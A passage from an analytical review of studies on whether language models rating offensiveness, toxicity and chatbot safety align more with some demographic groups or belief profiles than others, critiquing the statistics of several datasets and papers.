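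Black raters' scores were further from the models' scores than those of comparable White raters, by 0.22 points for GPT-4o and 0.19 for Claude. This is roughly equivalent to one in five Black raters being a full point further away and the rest no further. Asian raters were 0.09 and 0.03 points further away than White raters, and Latino raters were slightly closer, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The Latino estimate is based on only 95 ratings.

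The distance also grew by 0.01 points per year of the rater's age, or 0.4 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. Because the paper rounds to two decimals, the yearly increase could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015 points, and the forty-year gap anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. Claude's yearly increase rounds to 0.00 with one of the two prompts, so its true gap is probably near the lower end. Even a gap of 0.2 points would be as large as the racial gap, which gets far more attention.

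Neither gender nor education had a significant effect on offensiveness. Less education predicted a larger distance on politeness, but the comparison group, people without a high school diploma, gave only 76 of 11,151 ratings.

All the demographic traits together explained 1.4% of the variation in the distance between a rater's score and the model's for GPT-4o, and 1.6% for Claude. Adding differences among comments and among raters raised this to about 32%. With demographics controlled for, individual raters still varied by a standard deviation of 0.23 to 0.27 points, which is slightly larger than the gap between Black and White raters. Knowing that a person is Black therefore does little to predict how far that person's rating will be from the model's.

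A gap between groups can be real even when it explains little of the variation in ratings. Black raters gave 559 of the 4,500 ratings, about an eighth, so a modest shift in their ratings can't explain much of the total variation, however consistent it is. Schäfer and colleagues call the effects small and decline to name a single default persona. That seems right to me, since age and race appear to have separate effects on an otherwise noisy measure.

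They also looked for the default by assigning the model different identities and checking which one changed its answers least. GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings moved by 0.18 points when it had to answer as a man, 0.20 as a woman and 0.29 as a non-binary person. The smaller shifts for a man and a woman are weak evidence that either is the default, because irrelevant details, such as a house number or a favorite color, moved the ratings by about 0.24 points on average.

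### Nine more models and the question of gender

*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023, with a conference version in 2025) tested nine models on POPQUORN's comments and emails. It asked the models how "a person" would rate each text and measured how far their answers were from each group's average rating. The table gives the difference between two groups' distances, in points on the five-point scale. A positive number means the model was further from the first group, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

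| Model | Offensiveness: Black vs. White | Offensiveness: Asian vs. White | Offensiveness: women vs. men | Politeness: women vs. men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 0.23* | 0.25* | −0.03 | −0.06* |
| FLAN-UL2 | 0.06* | 0.05 | −0.05* | −0.04* |
| Tulu 2 7B | −0.07* | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 0.06* | 0.13* | 0.01 | −0.02* |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.32* | 0.27* | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4 | 0.22* | 0.22* | −0.04 | −0.07* |
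| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09* | 0.09* | −0.02 | −0.05* |
| Mistral 7B | 0.04 | 0.08* | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.04 | 0.11* | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Most of the racial differences are in the same direction as in the other studies. On offensiveness, six of the nine models were significantly further from Black raters than from White raters, and seven were significantly further from Asian raters. The paper describes the models as consistently closer to White raters, which is true of politeness but too strong for offensiveness. Tulu 2 7B was closer to Black raters, though it gave no valid answer for 7.5% of the comments, more than any other model.

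The three teams disagree about whether models' default ratings are very slightly closer to women's than to men's, but hardly at all about the size of the difference. Sun and colleagues report a minor lean toward women, while the other two teams found no gender default. The lean Sun and colleagues found is almost entirely in politeness ratings, where five models were significantly closer to women, by 0.07 points at most. Only FLAN-UL2 was significantly closer to women on offensiveness. Schäfer and colleagues also estimated that their models were 0.05 points closer to women on politeness, but that estimate wasn't precise enough to be significant. A large gender default on offensiveness would have been surprising, since men and women in POPQUORN gave the comments nearly the same average rating (1.88 and 1.89).

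The way this study measures distance probably inflates the racial gaps. White raters judged all 1,500 comments, Black raters only 1,003 and Asian raters only 708. Going by the overall number of ratings, a comment that had any Black raters had fewer than two on average, compared with six or seven White raters. An average of one or two ratings varies more from comment to comment, so any prediction will tend to miss it by more, whether or not the model has a default. Schäfer and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the model with one person at a time, so their gap of 0.22 for GPT-4o is more convincing than the same gap that Sun and colleagues found for GPT-4.

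Together these three studies cover more than 30 models, but on offensiveness they all used the same comments and the same pool of raters, so, like the five sources in NLPositionality's table, they aren't separate confirmations. The sample described above includes 559 ratings by Black people, about a third of such ratings in the full dataset. At 50 comments per rater, the full dataset probably has only about 30 Black raters for this task. If those raters happen to be unusual, every model will appear to have the same default.

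### Newer models and a different set of raters

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) provides a check with other raters, using a test it introduced of whether a model can stand in for a human rater. One of its datasets was DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations with enough Latino raters to analyze separately.

The test draws three people's answers for each conversation and measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three answers with the model's and recalculates alpha. It repeats this 300 times, each time with a new random sample of conversations and raters. A model passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, alpha falls by no more than a tenth of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus the human alpha. On DICES-350, the human alpha is 0.20, so the disagreement is 0.80 and alpha may fall by up to 0.08, to 0.12.

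Four of the 11 models given this test passed when the three raters could come from any group: Google's Gemma 3 12B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each was tested with the prompt style that suited it best. Omar and colleagues then repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race, with the model replacing, for example, one of three Black raters. Only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only with Latino raters, while GPT-5.6 Luna failed with three groups, including Latino raters. Gemma is the smallest of the four and was already available in 2025, so choosing a newer or larger model doesn't guarantee a better match with every group.

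The paper concludes that testing each group separately exposes a misalignment that pooled testing hides. Pooled testing can hide misalignment, but the evidence that it did so here is weak. All the failures were narrow, and with 13 groups to pass, a model that is equally suitable for all of them can easily fail in one by chance. A failure also means only that the data didn't show the replacement to be harmless, not that it does harm.

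Careless raters may also have affected the results. Omar and colleagues used all 123 participants, including 19 who were later dropped from DICES for careless work. Their sample has 22 Latino raters, the same number as after the cleaning, while every other racial group shrank. So apparently none of the careless raters was Latino. This means the model always replaced a careful rater in the Latino group, while in the other groups it sometimes replaced a careless one, which is an easy standard to meet. Rerunning the test on the 104 remaining raters would show whether the failures persist.

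These results don't confirm the White default that the POPQUORN studies found, either. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra passed with Black and Asian raters as well as with White raters. The test isn't designed to rank groups, though, and passing with White raters is especially weak evidence. White raters had the lowest agreement of all 13 groups (an alpha of 0.14), and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Eight of the 13 groups fall short of this threshold. Latino raters agreed with one another most, at 0.25, but since DICES ratings cover safety as a whole, a model could fail the test with Latino raters and still match their views on offensive language.

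Other recent work suggests that language models do not all share a single default. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that models do not share a definition of safety, and that raw percentages of agreement can make them look far more consistent than they are. Users who switch models may therefore get a different default.

Models also agree only weakly with raters in general. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) compared toxicity ratings from five small open-weight models with human ratings from a dataset other than POPQUORN. It measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and gives partial credit for near misses. Without demographic information in the prompt, Mistral 7B scored 0.28, and the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models all scored below 0.30. For models like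 these, disagreement with people of every background is a bigger problem than differences between groups.

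## The case that demographic identity explains little of the agreement

Several research teams argue that the differences in how well models match different groups are small and vary between datasets, so a person's race, gender or education hardly helps predict whether a model will agree with them about a post. On this view, a finding that models agree more with women than with men reflects the dataset more than the models.

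### Five datasets instead of one

Alipour and colleagues make the most thorough version of this argument, using 219,359 pooled ratings. They combined NLPositionality and POPQUORN with 626 posts from Sap and colleagues, many of which target Black people, and with two much larger collections of online posts, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus from UC Berkeley and the Social Bias Inference Corpus. The version published in 2025 tests GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Solar 10.7B, a smaller open model.

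Unlike Santy and colleagues, Alipour and colleagues tested whether two groups' correlations with a model differed more than they would by chance. The table gives the correlations for GPT-4o mini.

| Dataset | Ratings (rounded) | Men | Women | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues | 3,300 | 0.76 | 0.77 | – | 0.72 | – | 0.80 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 90,200 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
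| NLPositionality | 4,400 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| POPQUORN | 12,100 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | – | 0.67 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 109,300 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the model is closer to women than to men and closer to White raters than to Hispanic raters. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus, both differences are reversed. The differences are statistically significant or close to it in both datasets. Four of the seven pairs of groups that the paper compares change order between datasets.

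All three models correlated less well with Black raters than with White raters in all five datasets, which fits what Sun and colleagues found for most of their nine models. Alipour and colleagues call this the only consistent gap, but the gap between Asian and White raters is nearly as consistent. All three models correlated less well with Asian raters in each of the four datasets that include them, though the difference in NLPositionality was too small to be significant.

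Even the Black–White gap depends somewhat on the method. The figures above use each group's average rating. When the researchers used each group's majority vote instead, GPT-4o mini's gap on POPQUORN fell from 0.25 to 0.13, and Gemini's correlation on Sap and colleagues' posts was 0.01 higher with Black raters than with White raters.

### What predicts a match

To avoid relying on group averages, Alipour and colleagues also looked at individual ratings. The model chose exactly the same answer as the rater about 60% of the time. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how each factor changed the odds of a match.

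The first regression predicted whether a model's rating matched a rater's, using only the rater's gender and ethnicity and the dataset the rating came from. For GPT-4o mini, its pseudo-R² was 0.015, on a scale from 0 (no better than guessing from the overall match rate) to 1 (perfect prediction). Most of that 0.015 probably comes from the datasets, since a model is more likely to match a rater when there are three options than when there are five. In a separate test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two datasets that both use five-point scales, the pseudo-R² was only 0.002.

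The second regression added several factors:

- Difficulty is how evenly the raters' answers to a post spread over the options. It equals the entropy of the answers minus the logarithm of the number of options. On a three-option question, it is 0 if the raters split evenly and −1.10 if they all agree.
- Sensitivity is the rater's rank among the people who judged the same post, from the least to the most offended.
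- Within-group agreement is how close the rater's answer is to the average answer of their own ethnic group, with a separate measure for gender.
- The rater's own label is there because a model that calls many posts offensive will match raters who do the same, whoever they are.

Pseudo-R² rose to 0.213. The next table converts GPT-4o mini's coefficients into percentage-point changes from a 60% chance of a match. For factors measured on a scale, it shows the effect of an increase of two standard deviations, for example from one below the average to one above.

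| Change | First regression | With the added factors |
|---|---|---|
| Black rater instead of White | −1.7 | −2.9 |
| Asian rater instead of White | −4.3 | −3.1 |
| Hispanic rater instead of White | +1.2 | −1.1 (not significant) |
| Woman instead of man | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| More difficult post | | −39 |
| More offensive label from the rater | | +30 |
| More sensitive rater | | +11 |
| Closer to own ethnic group's average | | +6 |
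| Closer to own gender's average | | +5 |

The figure for Black raters in the last column comes from a coefficient of −0.118, which multiplies the odds of a match by e^−0.118, or 0.89. A 60% chance means odds of 1.5 to 1, which fall to 1.33 to 1, or a 57.1% chance. So if GPT-4o mini matches 60 of 100 ratings by White people, it matches about 57 of 100 by Black people who are comparable on the other factors. Moving from an easy post to a difficult one reduces the number of matches by more than ten times as much. This difference in size is the best evidence for the second position.

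The two largest datasets supply 91% of the ratings in the published regression, so its results are weak evidence about the other three. The regression also has no term for individual raters and treats every rating as a separate piece of evidence, although 280 people gave half of them. That makes the small demographic effects look more certain than they are.

### Controls made from the ratings

The increase from 0.015 to 0.213 isn't a fair comparison between identity and everything else. Difficulty, sensitivity and agreement all come from the ratings, including the rating the model has to match, so they have an advantage in predicting the match over race and gender, which are settled before the rater sees a post.

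Controls for post difficulty can also remove part of a real difference between groups, a problem known as over-control. Suppose three White raters and the model all consider a post harmless. Because the raters agree, the post counts as easy. If a Black rater who finds the post offensive replaces one of them, its difficulty rises from −1.10 to −0.46 on a three-option question. The regression then attributes part of the model's mismatch with the Black rater to the post's difficulty, even though no rater hesitated. With fifty raters per post, one dissenter would barely change the difficulty, but the two largest datasets have fewer than three ratings per post on average.

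Controlling for sensitivity and the rater's own label raises the problem more directly. If Black raters find certain posts more offensive than White raters do, that is the group difference. A regression that holds sensitivity and label constant compares Black and White raters who reacted the same way, so it sets aside the cases where they reacted differently.

When the controls were added, the Black–White gap grew for GPT-4o mini, from 1.7 to 2.9 points, and Solar's coefficient more than doubled, from −0.073 to −0.177. Only Gemini's coefficient shrank, from −0.035 to −0.025, and it stopped being significant. If over-control had hidden most of the gap, adding the controls should have shrunk it. Alipour and colleagues acknowledge that the added factors don't account for the racial gap.

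This doesn't rule out over-control, because one control can widen an estimated gap while another shrinks it. Sensitive raters match the models more often, so if the Black raters were more sensitive on average, part of their gap would have been hidden until the regression held sensitivity constant. The control for difficulty could still have removed another part of the gap. The gap between Asian and White raters did shrink for all three models, either because Asian raters happened to judge harder posts or because the controls absorbed a real difference, and the published figures can't show which.

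Whether to use controls also depends on what the figure is for. A platform that wants to know how often its model's judgments will differ from those of Black users needs the gap without controls, since its users won't be matched for sensitivity. A researcher who wants to know why the judgments differ needs controls, preferably ones that don't come from the same ratings, such as a separate judgment of how ambiguous each post is.

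### Three models, four tasks and three prompts

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, reach the firmer conclusion that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when researchers label data with language models. They used GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B on four tasks: toxicity in the NLPositionality posts, toxicity in Wikipedia comments, and offensiveness and politeness in POPQUORN. Each model labeled each text with three differently worded prompts, which produced 75,223 labels in all. They then compared these labels with each human annotator's answer.

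| Task | College-educated raters vs. others | Men vs. others | White raters vs. others |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLPositionality toxicity | Less agreement | Less | Less |
| POPQUORN offensiveness | Less | Less (GPT-4o mini only) | More |
| POPQUORN politeness | More | Less | More |
| Wikipedia toxicity | No significant difference | More | No data on race |

Some of the politeness differences were not significant, but no column has the same answer in every row. On the NLPositionality posts, the models agreed less with White and college-educated volunteers, although Santy and colleagues had ranked these groups at or near the top for alignment. The results differ partly because matches with single ratings and correlations with group averages measure different things.

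The differences were also small. Brown and colleagues report group probabilities of agreement between 0.46 and 0.55. These appear to be regression coefficients converted into probabilities, where 0.5 means no preference for either group. If so, the most extreme value corresponds to a gap of about five percentage points, somewhat larger than the three points for Black raters above.

Disagreement among the raters was by far the strongest predictor of whether a model agreed with any one of them. This is partly due to arithmetic. If six raters give the same answer, a model can agree with all six, but if they split three and three, it can agree with at most three. Brown and colleagues recognize this, and they also interpret disagreement as a sign that people and models struggle with the same texts. A regression is not enough to support that interpretation, because the arithmetic alone would produce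 a strong effect.

They guarded against over-control by also running the regression without disagreement, and the demographic results stayed largely the same. This makes their estimates more credible and makes it less likely that difficulty is obscuring a large gap in similar data.

To check whether models favor the majority, they combined all raters who weren't White into one group. In NLPositionality, GPT-4o mini matches Asian raters almost as well as White raters, and Black raters are the only group it matches much less well. Because Asian raters outnumber Black raters almost three to one, combining the two groups would hide most of the gap that Alipour and colleagues found everywhere. The study gives good reason to doubt that models generally favor majority groups, but it can't show that no single minority is worse off.

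Within each task, the three models mostly leaned the same way. Brown and colleagues infer that the leanings come from the texts and the raters, not from the models. But models trained on similar text would also lean the same way, so the stronger evidence for their view is that the leanings change between tasks. The additional tests by Alipour and colleagues suggest that the model matters too. On the same two datasets and with the same controls, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched Black raters about seven percentage points less often than White raters, while Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had no significant gap.

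### When everyone rates the same conversations

DICES-350 allows a cleaner comparison because all its raters judged all 350 conversations, so no group can look hard to match merely because its members saw harder texts. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) used it to test GPT-4, after removing 11 raters who contradicted the majority on more than 80% of the conversations, which left 112 raters.

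GPT-4's verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the share of raters who called each conversation unsafe. The figure was 0.51 for the median rater and 0.72 for the average of three randomly chosen raters. So GPT-4 tracked the pool's judgments better than most individual raters did, but not as well as three raters averaged together.

The researchers then calculated GPT-4's correlation with each of ten groups, such as Black women and Asian men. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the demographic labels among the raters 5,000 times and recalculated the correlations. This shows how well GPT-4 matches random groups of the same size, which accounts for small groups having noisier averages. The correlations for all ten real groups fell within the range that covers 99% of the shuffled results.

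Movva and colleagues don't present this as proof that the groups are equal, because they consider the dataset underpowered, meaning that it has too few raters to detect differences that might matter. For Latina women, the range ran from 0.44 to 0.64, so a true correlation 0.08 below the middle of the range could not have been distinguished from chance. That difference is as large as the gap between Black and White raters on Sap and colleagues' posts. Prabhakaran and colleagues had earlier found that the groups in DICES do rate safety differently, with White men more likely to call conversations safe, but a dataset large enough to show such differences can still be too small to show which group a model resembles.

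They also measured how much individual raters' correlations with GPT-4 varied. The standard deviation was 0.107 across the whole pool and ranged from 0.075 to 0.132 within the ten groups, so people of the same race and gender often differed from one another as much as people in general did. This is good evidence that race and gender are poor predictors of an individual's correlation, but weak evidence against a modest gap between groups. If half the raters belonged to a group whose correlations were 0.05 lower on average, removing that difference would only reduce the standard deviation from 0.107 to about 0.104.

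GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that more than half of the raters considered unsafe, and in 17 of these the chatbot gave advice. In one, a user admitted to cheating on his wife and the chatbot recommended open and honest communication. About 77% of raters called this unsafe, while GPT-4 rated it completely safe. GPT-4 also rated 21 conversations unsafe that most raters accepted, usually because the chatbot had repeated a stereotype or failed to challenge a hateful remark. Differences like these come from differing standards for what a chatbot should do, and adding more raters from any one group would be unlikely to resolve them.

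### What a small average can hide

An average difference of three percentage points can include a much larger difference on posts about the group in question, because most posts in a large collection have nothing to do with that group. For example, a collection might have 100 posts, ten of them about Black people. If a model matches 60% of ratings by both Black and White people on the other 90 posts, but 70% of White people's ratings and 40% of Black people's on those ten, its overall rates are 61% for White people and 58% for Black people. The gap is three points overall and 30 points on the ten posts. Alipour and colleagues list the target of offensive language among the factors that could improve their regression.

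The 2025 dataset *ModelCitizens* contains toxicity ratings from people inside and outside the groups that posts target, and the difference between their ratings depended on the target. Outsiders rated posts targeting Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did, but they rated posts targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. Because the difference runs in both directions, averaging over targets will cancel some of it.

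Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, demonstrate the same cancellation with a simulation of two comments. Men and women disagree about which comment is toxic, but when the comments are pooled, both groups have given the same mixture of high and low ratings. To avoid this, they measure polarization, the degree to which ratings form separate peaks, for each comment. They then test whether dividing the raters by a trait accounts for more of the polarization than dividing them at random into groups of the same sizes. In four datasets on toxicity, hate speech and chatbot safety, race and gender consistently accounted for more than the random groups.

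Their study compares people with one another and not with a model, so it doesn't show that models agree more with one group than another. It does show that weak average effects aren't a good reason to ignore race and gender. When two groups hold opposite views of a comment, a model that gives a single verdict can't match both.

It is still unclear whether models do worse with Black raters specifically on posts about Black people. Sap and colleagues' posts are a natural place to look, but GPT-4o mini's gap there is 0.08, against 0.25 on POPQUORN's general Reddit comments. The two gaps are hard to compare because Sap and colleagues' posts have more Black raters each, which makes the averages more reliable. The question's wording may also matter, since raters of Sap and colleagues' posts and the Social Bias Inference Corpus were asked whether a post could offend *anyone*. People who disagree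 about whether a post offends them may still agree that it would offend somebody, so this question could make groups look more alike than they are.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) reports that demographic factors account for about 8% of the variance in ratings of sexism in English and Spanish tweets. But that 8% is what remains after accounting for differences among tweets, raters and languages, and all of it seems to be random error. Those three sources have variances of 33.72, 5.54 and 0.30, and this kind of regression fixes the error variance at about 3.29, which is 7.7% of the total. The calculation does not include the demographic effects.

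Some of those effects were large. Mohammadi and colleagues estimate that a Black rater's odds of calling a given tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of a comparable White rater, and that living in Africa instead of Europe multiplied the odds by 0.06. Together, these estimates imply that a Black rater in Africa was less likely to call the tweet sexist than a comparable White rater in Europe. The category "Black" therefore covers people whose judgments differ widely, and this variation supports the second position better than the 8% does.

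Even the fuller regression by Alipour and colleagues leaves most of the variation in matches unexplained. They suggest that attitudes to free speech may be among the missing causes. *Who and What?* (2026) found that the only rater characteristics to predict toxicity ratings in all three splits of its data were attitudes to the post being rated, such as whether the rater thought it should be removed.

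## The case that beliefs matter more than demographic identity

The third position is that raters disagree mainly because they believe different things. Two White women of the same age may disagree about whether racism is still a problem in the United States, and if so, they will probably also disagree about a post that makes light of racism. Sap and colleagues therefore asked raters about their beliefs as well as their race, gender and politics. They also looked at three kinds of post separately: posts with an anti-Black message, vulgar posts, and posts in African American English (AAE), a group of dialects that toxicity classifiers have often flagged wrongly. All the raters lived in the United States, so the results can't show whether differing moral values explain disagreements between countries.

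### Fifteen posts and 641 raters

In the first study, 641 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated the same 15 posts, so differences between raters can't come from their having seen different posts. There were five posts of each kind. In one anti-Black post, the writer asks why there is no white history month, and in one vulgar post, the writer swears about mosquito bites.

The raters then answered questions about seven attitudes. The scale for racist beliefs measures denial of racial inequality and resentment toward minorities. One of its items is the claim that discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States. The table shows how each characteristic correlated with a rater's average offensiveness rating. A dash means the correlation wasn't significant.

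| Rater characteristic | Anti-Black posts | Vulgar posts |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | – |
| Altruism | 0.38 | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.17 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | – |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | 0.25 |
| Insistence on correct English | −0.15 | 0.11 |
| Woman instead of man | 0.16 | – |
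| Black instead of White | 0.10 | – |

The figures for race and gender are conversions. Sap and colleagues report these two as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The formula for turning d into a correlation is

r = d / √(d² + 1/(pq))

where p and q are the two groups' shares of the raters. For race, d is 0.30. Black people made up about 13% of the Black and White raters, so r is 0.10. With equal numbers of both, it would be 0.15.

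Racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in how offensive raters found the anti-Black posts, and race accounts for 1% or 2%, based on the squared correlations. On the five-point scale, Black raters averaged 3.85 and White raters 3.59, a gap of 0.26 points. The gap between raters one standard deviation above the average in racist beliefs and those one standard deviation below it would be about 0.9 points.

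This comparison somewhat favors beliefs over race, because the measure of beliefs has two problems that the measure of race doesn't. First, the belief questions resemble the posts. One of the anti-Black posts claims that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal, so asking people whether they agree that discrimination is no longer a problem is almost the same as asking them about that post. Second, the belief questions came after the ratings, so some people may have answered them in a way that justified the ratings they had just given.

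Beliefs also had much weaker effects on the other posts. No characteristic in the table correlated significantly with how offensive raters found the AAE posts. People with stronger racist beliefs rated these posts as slightly more racist, with a correlation of only 0.09. Sap and colleagues had expected White raters to find the AAE posts more toxic than Black raters did, but found no significant difference.

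### 571 posts and a reversal

The second study was closer to how researchers usually build a dataset. It had 173 raters and 571 posts, and each post went to two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black people. To save time, raters answered only one question per attitude.

Raters' race and gender had no significant effect on ratings of any kind of post. People with stronger racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive (a regression coefficient of −0.13) but AAE posts as more offensive (0.13, just short of significance). Conservatives also rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

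I find this reversal more persuasive than the large correlation in the first study. Rater sensitivity can't explain it, because someone who takes offense easily should give higher ratings to both kinds of post. These opposite effects could largely cancel out in a collection that mixes the two kinds.

The null result for race is less informative because only about 35 of the 173 raters were Black, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The study also ran a separate regression for each characteristic, so the results don't directly show whether race still matters among people with the same beliefs.

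Evidence from larger datasets is mixed. *Who and What?* found that attitudes to a post predicted its toxicity ratings in one dataset. But in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, whose raters also answered questions about their attitudes, no characteristic of the raters had a clear effect by itself. Most of the clear effects came from wording in the posts, such as ethnic slurs. The analysis shrinks small and uncertain effects toward zero, so it doesn't rule out modest effects of race or belief.

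### Whose ratings Perspective matched

Sap and colleagues also checked whose ratings Perspective API's scores matched on the 571 posts. They split the raters at the average of each attitude scale and correlated each group's ratings with API scores collected in October 2021.

For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in racist beliefs. This result is weak, because its p-value of 0.056 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05 and the same comparison for offensiveness ratings showed no significant gap. The researchers also made 20 comparisons for anti-Black posts, covering ten characteristics and two kinds of rating. Chance alone would produce about two p-values below 0.1 in that many comparisons, and only this one was that low.

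Sap and colleagues also write that Perspective seems to underestimate the toxicity of anti-Black posts, much as raters high in racist beliefs do. The correlations can't show underestimation, because they don't depend on how high the scores are overall.

The results for AAE posts are stronger, with nine of the 20 comparisons below 0.1. Perspective's scores matched the racism ratings of people who insist on correct English better than other people's, by 0.14. But the largest gap, 0.22, was between women and men, and the scores were closer to women's ratings. The case study, which Sap and colleagues call merely a pilot study, therefore suggests that Perspective matched some people better than others, but not that beliefs mattered more than identity.

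### From group averages to individual raters

Even when two groups' average ratings really differ, those averages are a poor guide to how any one member will rate a post. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring individuals' behavior from group averages the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that White raters may be more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, but this isn't true of every White rater.

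The 15-post study shows how much Black and White raters' judgments can overlap. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.30 means that a randomly chosen Black rater would find the anti-Black posts more offensive than a randomly chosen White rater would about 58% of the time. Beliefs are a better but still unreliable guide, since if two raters differ in racist beliefs, the one with weaker racist beliefs would find the posts more offensive about 67% of the time.

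Orlikowski and colleagues used 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 people to test whether demographics help a model predict individual ratings. Their basic model learned each person's rating habits from that person's other ratings. A second version also learned rating habits shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and a third did the same with people shuffled randomly between groups.

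They measured accuracy with macro F1, which gives equal weight to toxic and non-toxic labels and has a maximum of 100. For men, the basic model scored 68.0, the version with real gender groups 67.7 and the version with random groups 67.6. For women, the scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4, in the same order. No difference was significant for any group. But all three versions had learned from each person's own ratings, so demographics could only help by adding information that those ratings didn't provide.

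In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) removed that advantage by testing a model on people whose ratings were not in its training data. They trained Llama 3 8B on five datasets with 147,297 ratings in all, including POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings and DICES-350. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an ID number that linked all of that person's ratings.

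Demographics slightly improved the model's predictions for raters it had seen in training, and raters' ID numbers improved them much more. For new raters, demographics made a negligible difference. The improvement from demographics came mostly from raters with a combination of traits that nobody else shared. If a dataset has only one Asian woman in her sixties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number does, so the model can learn how she rates without learning anything about Asian women in general.

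An ID number captures anything consistent about a person, including their beliefs, their sensitivity and a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. These results are therefore evidence against the importance of demographics, but they don't show that beliefs matter instead.

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of a person's past ratings and wrote a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model then used this value profile to predict the person's other ratings. For comparison, it also predicted them from the past ratings, from demographics, and from the text alone.

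Sorensen and colleagues measured how much the profiles, past ratings and demographics each reduced the prediction error. Across four large datasets, two of them on toxicity or hate speech, the profiles preserved over 70% of the benefit of the past ratings. Demographics helped little, except in a survey of political opinions, where they included party affiliation.

However, nobody in this experiment stated their values. A language model guessed the profiles from ratings on the same task, which gives the profiles an advantage over demographics similar to that of the controls in the regression by Alipour and colleagues.

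The profiles may also describe how easily people take offense, a simpler trait than values, and this may be the strongest predictor here. On a larger DICES dataset with 990 conversations, sorting raters into two profiles preserved 60% of the benefit of their past ratings. One profile describes a high tolerance for offensive language and the other a strong reaction to negativity, which is close to what Alipour and colleagues call sensitivity. When Sorensen and colleagues used four profiles, each one included people from all demographic groups in nearly equal proportions.

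### Differing values or misread instructions

Raters can also disagree because some misunderstood the task. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to separate misunderstandings from differences in values, using the labels of all 123 raters in DICES-350.

The researchers first had a language model list what each conversation contained, such as a false claim by the user or a change of subject by the chatbot. For each rater, they then looked for simple rules that would reproduce the rater's labels. A rule might be that a conversation is unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject. A conversation that matches no rule counts as safe. In a test on five language models, the rules and a similar scoring method reproduced 71% to 83% of the models' labels.

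Oesterling and colleagues compared each person's rules with rules learned from safety experts' labels and found several kinds of disagreement. Some raters misread the task, which was to judge only the chatbot's reply. They called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even though the reply was fine. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues attribute this disagreement to ambiguity, because the instructions didn't clearly cover these cases.

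The researchers compared rules learned from the majority vote of each demographic group to find differences in values. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials considered the response unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which college-educated raters called unsafe and raters with a high school education or less called safe.

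Ambiguity and differing values are hard to tell apart here. Disagreement about a chatbot that changes the subject counts as a sign of unclear instructions when it is between individuals, but of differing values when it is between generations. A group could also have a distinctive rule because more of its members misread the task or rated carelessly, and the 123 raters include the 19 careless ones mentioned earlier. Oesterling and colleagues say that their method shows what raters disagree about but not why. The method's clearest contribution is therefore its evidence that raters misread the task, since some studies of group differences may have mistaken such misreading for a difference in perspective.

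### Whether models side with one political camp

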